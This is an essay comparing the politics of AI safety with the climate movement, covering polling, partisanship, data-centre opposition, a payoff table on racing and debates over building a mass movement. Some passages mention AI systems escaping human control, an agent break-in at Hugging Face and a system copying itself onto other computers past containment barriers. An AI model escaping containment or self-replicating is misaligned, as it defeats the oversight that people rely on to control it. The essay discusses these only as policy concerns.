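The Pentagon treated warming as a problem to cope with and had no reason to want more of it. But an AI system that might escape human control could also find weaknesses in an enemy's software, so a general who accepts everything campaigners say about its power may conclude that the country needs it first. The security frame, which did little to slow warming, could therefore speed up the AI development that campaigners are worried about.

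President Trump used the argument this way in September 2026, when he played down concerns about AI on the grounds that the United States must beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). In a Politico poll that month, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to accept slower progress, and perhaps falling behind, to reduce the risk (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). The Fox News poll that found a large majority for careful development asked a different question, so public opinion on this trade-off may depend heavily on the wording.

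Security concerns have also quickly produced action on AI. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that it alarmed senior officials in an administration that had wanted to leave AI alone. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the resulting policy concentrates too much on cyberattacks. Giving defenders early access to a model like Mythos makes sense because they can repair their software before attackers get the model. Early access would help much less with a model that could design new germs, since nobody could stockpile a vaccine against each one before release.

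Some measures would suit both China hawks and people worried about catastrophe. One is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. That would help keep an American lead and stop terrorists from running a stolen copy, but it wouldn't help if the company that built the model lost control of it.

The two groups disagree about a pause in development. Leicht calls it "essentially an asymmetric treaty", because it would hold back one of the few things the United States does much better than China and give China time to improve its own chips. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, warns against assuming that China will never cooperate. Climate campaigners long saw China as a wrecker, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. China earns money from selling those panels, though, and holding back AI offers no comparable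 business.

### What would play the part of soot?

Climate campaigners could point to health harms that researchers could measure and trace to particular chimneys. AI campaigners have nothing as exact for catastrophic risk. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* compares AI safety with road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. Nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe fell last year. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that scientists can measure warming objectively, while successful AI safety work may look like another uneventful year.

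In AI politics, harm to children is probably the nearest equivalent to soot. It is concrete, and parents don't need a theory of AI to worry about it. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes a UN meeting on AI governance where the loudest applause went to a call for action on AI's effects on children.

Immediate harms and catastrophic risks share a source less often in AI than in climate, though. Closing a coal plant removes both soot and carbon dioxide. But the chatbot that harms a teenager may be a small, cheap model, while a catastrophe would more likely involve the most capable ones. A company could make the chatbot safe for teenagers without changing its more capable models.

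AI's medical benefits also make a health framing harder to use than it was for climate, since, as the climate campaigner points out, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 50% of respondents picked AI's potential for health and science as one of the two things about it that made them most hopeful, and 36% picked its potential for the economy.

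Counting lives saved helped the case for climate rules, but it could hurt the case for AI rules. Suppose AI is on course to find a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, and a new law delays it by a year. Opponents can say that the law led to 10,000 deaths, while supporters have no agreed estimate of how many lives it saved by making a catastrophe less likely. Supporters can answer that rules for the most dangerous systems needn't touch medical AI. That is a good reply for specialized tools, but a weaker one if medical research uses the same general-purpose models that the rules cover.

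### Does the remedy reduce both harms?

Someone who worries about jobs and someone who worries about extinction may both want to "slow AI down" but mean different things by it. Leicht argues that 10% unemployment would lead to demands to pause the *deployment* of AI across the economy, but not necessarily the *development* of more powerful models.

Suppose a company uses 60,000 AI chips to serve customers and 40,000 for research. Congress then restricts AI agents in offices to protect jobs, and customer demand halves, which frees 30,000 chips. If the company moves them all to research, it has 70,000 chips for building better models, 75% more than before.

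The law has protected office workers but may, at least at first, have brought more dangerous systems closer. Over several years it could still speed up those systems, or it could delay them by leaving the company with less income to buy new chips. Scrubbers on coal plants had a similar problem, since they cleaned the air but slightly increased carbon dioxide emissions.

A rule about containing AI agents during tests, to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, would do better. Congress could require companies to keep untested agents off the public internet, monitor what they do, report every escape and let outside inspectors check the barriers. Businesses would be safer from break-ins, a familiar harm. A more dangerous system that tried to copy itself onto other computers would have to get past the same barriers, though they might not hold against a far more capable one.

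If the company stopped selling its models and kept improving them in private, the containment rule would still apply, but the office rule and age limits for chatbots would not. Whether a law would still apply is a useful test because, as Leicht points out, the scariest scenarios involve models that companies use internally, which thieves might steal or the companies might lose control of.

Data centres are a harder case. Opposition to them comes from both progressives and Trump supporters, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the opposition as partly a proxy for worries about jobs and daily life. Fewer data centres could slow AI development, because training powerful models takes a lot of computing. Local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion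 of potential investment, according to a report cited in Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

But a developer can also satisfy the neighbours. The article recommends that developers hire locally, avoid large tax breaks and support community institutions, as some solar companies have done. A town that drops its objection in return for quieter fans and a new school may have made a good deal, but these concessions will not make the models trained there any less dangerous.

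### Must AI become a partisan issue?

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied how American environmentalism became partisan, thinks it could have remained bipartisan, as it was in the 1980s. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he argues that climate campaigners allied themselves with Democrats such as Al Gore without also courting rising Republicans. Badly designed proposals made things worse by giving opponents something to rally against. In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to tax energy use, with exemptions for favoured industries, and in 1997 it backed the Kyoto Protocol even though the Senate had already rejected such a treaty.

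Heninger also warns about mission creep, the gradual expansion of a movement's aims. Environmental groups took liberal positions on unrelated subjects and reliably endorsed one party. If 60% of people agree with a group about AI and 60% agree with it on each of two unrelated issues, only about 22% will agree on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). This makes it harder to reach people through familiar harms, because a group that campaigns on jobs will soon have to take positions on taxes and unions.

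AI starts from a much less partisan position than climate. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 56 points in Pew's March poll on federal climate action, though the two polls asked different questions. Heninger notes that only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism in 1995, though others later joined in. On AI, a conservative organization, the Institute for Family Studies, is making the case for rules. *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, many in Republican-leaning states, found that most supported robust regulation.

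Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small edge on handling it (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant edge for Democrats.

There are signs that this could change. Republicans were about 15 points more worried than Democrats in Pew surveys in 2021 and 2023, but the two parties were level by 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that they still differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026).

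By Heninger's reasoning, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act is a risky bill to become known for. Two of the best-known left-wing members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, introduced it in spring 2026. It would ban new data centres until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and prevent higher electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticizes the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective" and says it has virtually no chance of passing.

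Still, campaigners can't keep AI a bipartisan issue by themselves. Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists for the partisan divide over climate, and he cautions against reading too much into one case. Gore's WE campaign recruited Newt Gingrich for an advertisement in 2008, but he disowned it when he later ran for president. The AI industry also chooses its political allies, and one pro-industry group planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to Transformer.

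### Fewer companies and less time

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. A law aimed at those companies wouldn't require anyone to buy a different car or heat their home another way. Second Thoughts expects the cost of AI safety measures to be trivial compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. Opponents would therefore find it harder to argue that the law will raise household bills, which has been a powerful argument against climate policy.

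This advantage may not last. Researchers at GovAI argue that controlling what companies build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies also need to prepare for harm from AI. Climate campaigners also benefited, after years of failed laws, when solar power became cheaper than coal. Safe AI may never become cheaper than unsafe AI, so AI campaigners can't count on similar help from the market.

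The bigger difference is that AI campaigners may have less time. The Apollo Alliance launched in 2004, and Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act 18 years later. Some experts think an AI catastrophe could happen within several years. If they are right, campaigners do not have time to repeat a message for a decade or wait for a new industry to create voters who will defend a law.

*What AI governance can learn from climate* suggests saving time by working through political relationships that climate groups and others have already built. Heninger's history suggests a drawback, since many of the climate movement's relationships in the United States are with Democrats.

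But public attention has grown much faster on AI than it did on climate. The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, according to Navigator Research. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI.

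The shorter timescale may also make the danger feel more personal, because many of the people an AI catastrophe could kill are already old enough to vote. *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2025) compares climate change and AI risk on eight attributes. It concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term problem, because it sets the interests of one generation more clearly against those of another.

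### Does the analogy fail because of the prize?

act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, argues that the comparison breaks down over the incentive to cooperate. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work.) The essay ranks what each of two countries or companies gets from holding back or pressing ahead, from 1 for the worst outcome to 4 for the best.

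| Your choice | The other side's choice | Your result on climate, in the long run | Your result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Press ahead | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Hold back | Presses ahead | 1 | 1 |
| Press ahead | Presses ahead | 2 | 2 |

If a country trusts the other to cut emissions, it does best by cutting too, because its payoff is 4 instead of 3. On AI, pressing ahead gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, with 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Both sides therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. The essay argues that climate damage builds up where everyone can see it and makes cooperation more attractive over time. The prize for winning the AI race doesn't shrink in the same way, and much of the danger stays hidden inside companies.

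The climate column is too optimistic. A country that keeps polluting while others cut emissions still gets most of the benefit of a stable climate, and it saves money. Governments have struggled with the temptation to do this for more than thirty years, so climate may be a better guide to AI than the essay suggests.

The essay also raises a good objection to its own AI column. Winning the race is worth a 4 only if the winner can control what it builds, and racing makes control less likely. Leaders who believed that pressing ahead would probably mean losing control would no longer see it as the best outcome, and evidence that powerful systems escape control could persuade them. Messages about jobs or children give leaders other reasons to support rules, but don't make winning look less attractive.

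### Should AI campaigners build a mass movement?

Some activists want to copy the climate movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who in 2023 summed up what works for climate activists as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, more usefully explained that climate groups' tactics range from blocking roads to shareholder activism, but their efforts add up because they all want to slow warming. She wonders whether groups concerned about AI could ever agree on a single aim.

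Second Thoughts is more hopeful. It points out that nobody starts an organization only to fight sea-level rise, because people see greenhouse gases as the common enemy, and it recommends a similarly broad alliance on AI. But lower emissions help people threatened by floods as well as people threatened by drought, while a gain for one group in an AI alliance may not help the others. For example, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* cites the 2023 screenwriters' strike as an early sign of resistance, but better contracts for screenwriters don't make a laboratory any less likely to lose control of a model.

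This is one reason why Leicht opposes building a movement at all. Movements need simple demands that last, while the right rules for AI keep changing. If campaigners had rallied people behind a limit on the computing used to train a model, they might now be stuck defending a limit that no longer makes sense. Labour and environmental organizations, which have more members than AI safety groups, could also take over the coalition. When it has to compromise, it may then drop its concern about catastrophe first.

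Leicht also worries that a manufactured movement would discredit real public concern. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he argues that they did so partly because the opposition was plainly genuine. If safety funders had organized that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

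Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes the opposing case in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. McCoy argues that Congress will deal with AI sooner or later, and that whichever organized groups turn up will shape the law. If people worried about catastrophe stay away, the law won't address their concerns. Relying on experts hasn't proved very secure, since Trump rescinded the AI order that safety advocates had won from the Biden administration.

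McCoy is right that expert influence can disappear with a change of government, but the climate record supports Leicht's fear of narrower policy. The movement is still small. About 300 people attended PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Signing a petition is much easier than attending a protest, so these figures overstate the difference in support, but the petition did stop the project.

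A more modest proposal is to create an AI counterpart to Climate Outreach, a British charity. The charity groups the public by values, studies which messages and speakers each group trusts, and offers its findings and training for free. AI campaigners could use this help, particularly in finding doctors, clergy and other familiar people to speak for them. Judging by the climate experiments, though, the gains would probably be small, and tailoring messages to each audience might add little.

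### When the stated reason is not the main one

A person can sincerely worry about both children and extinction, and talk mostly about children. This becomes a problem when the audience discovers a motive that the speaker hid. In 2026, according to Transformer, some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it, even though they shared the coalition's stated purpose.

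AI safety campaigners face more suspicion than most. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders struggle to judge how far to trust the field's stated motives when those motives lead to the same outcomes as seeking power. Opponents already exploit this suspicion. Vlasto accused Alex Bores, a New York politician who had backed AI safety rules, of acting for effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Leicht's narrow groups could face the same accusation if safety donors quietly funded them.

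John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, deals with the problem by stating his motive openly. "My primary concern is x-risk," or existential risk, he told Transformer, and he described jobs, children and data centres as "side roads" to it. Some listeners will lose interest, but opponents can't expose a motive he has already announced. Heninger thinks that being caught in dishonesty loses much more trust than making an honest case clumsily, though he cites no experiment. Researchers could test this by giving people the same child-safety message and telling some at the start, and others only afterwards, that the speaker's main concern is extinction.
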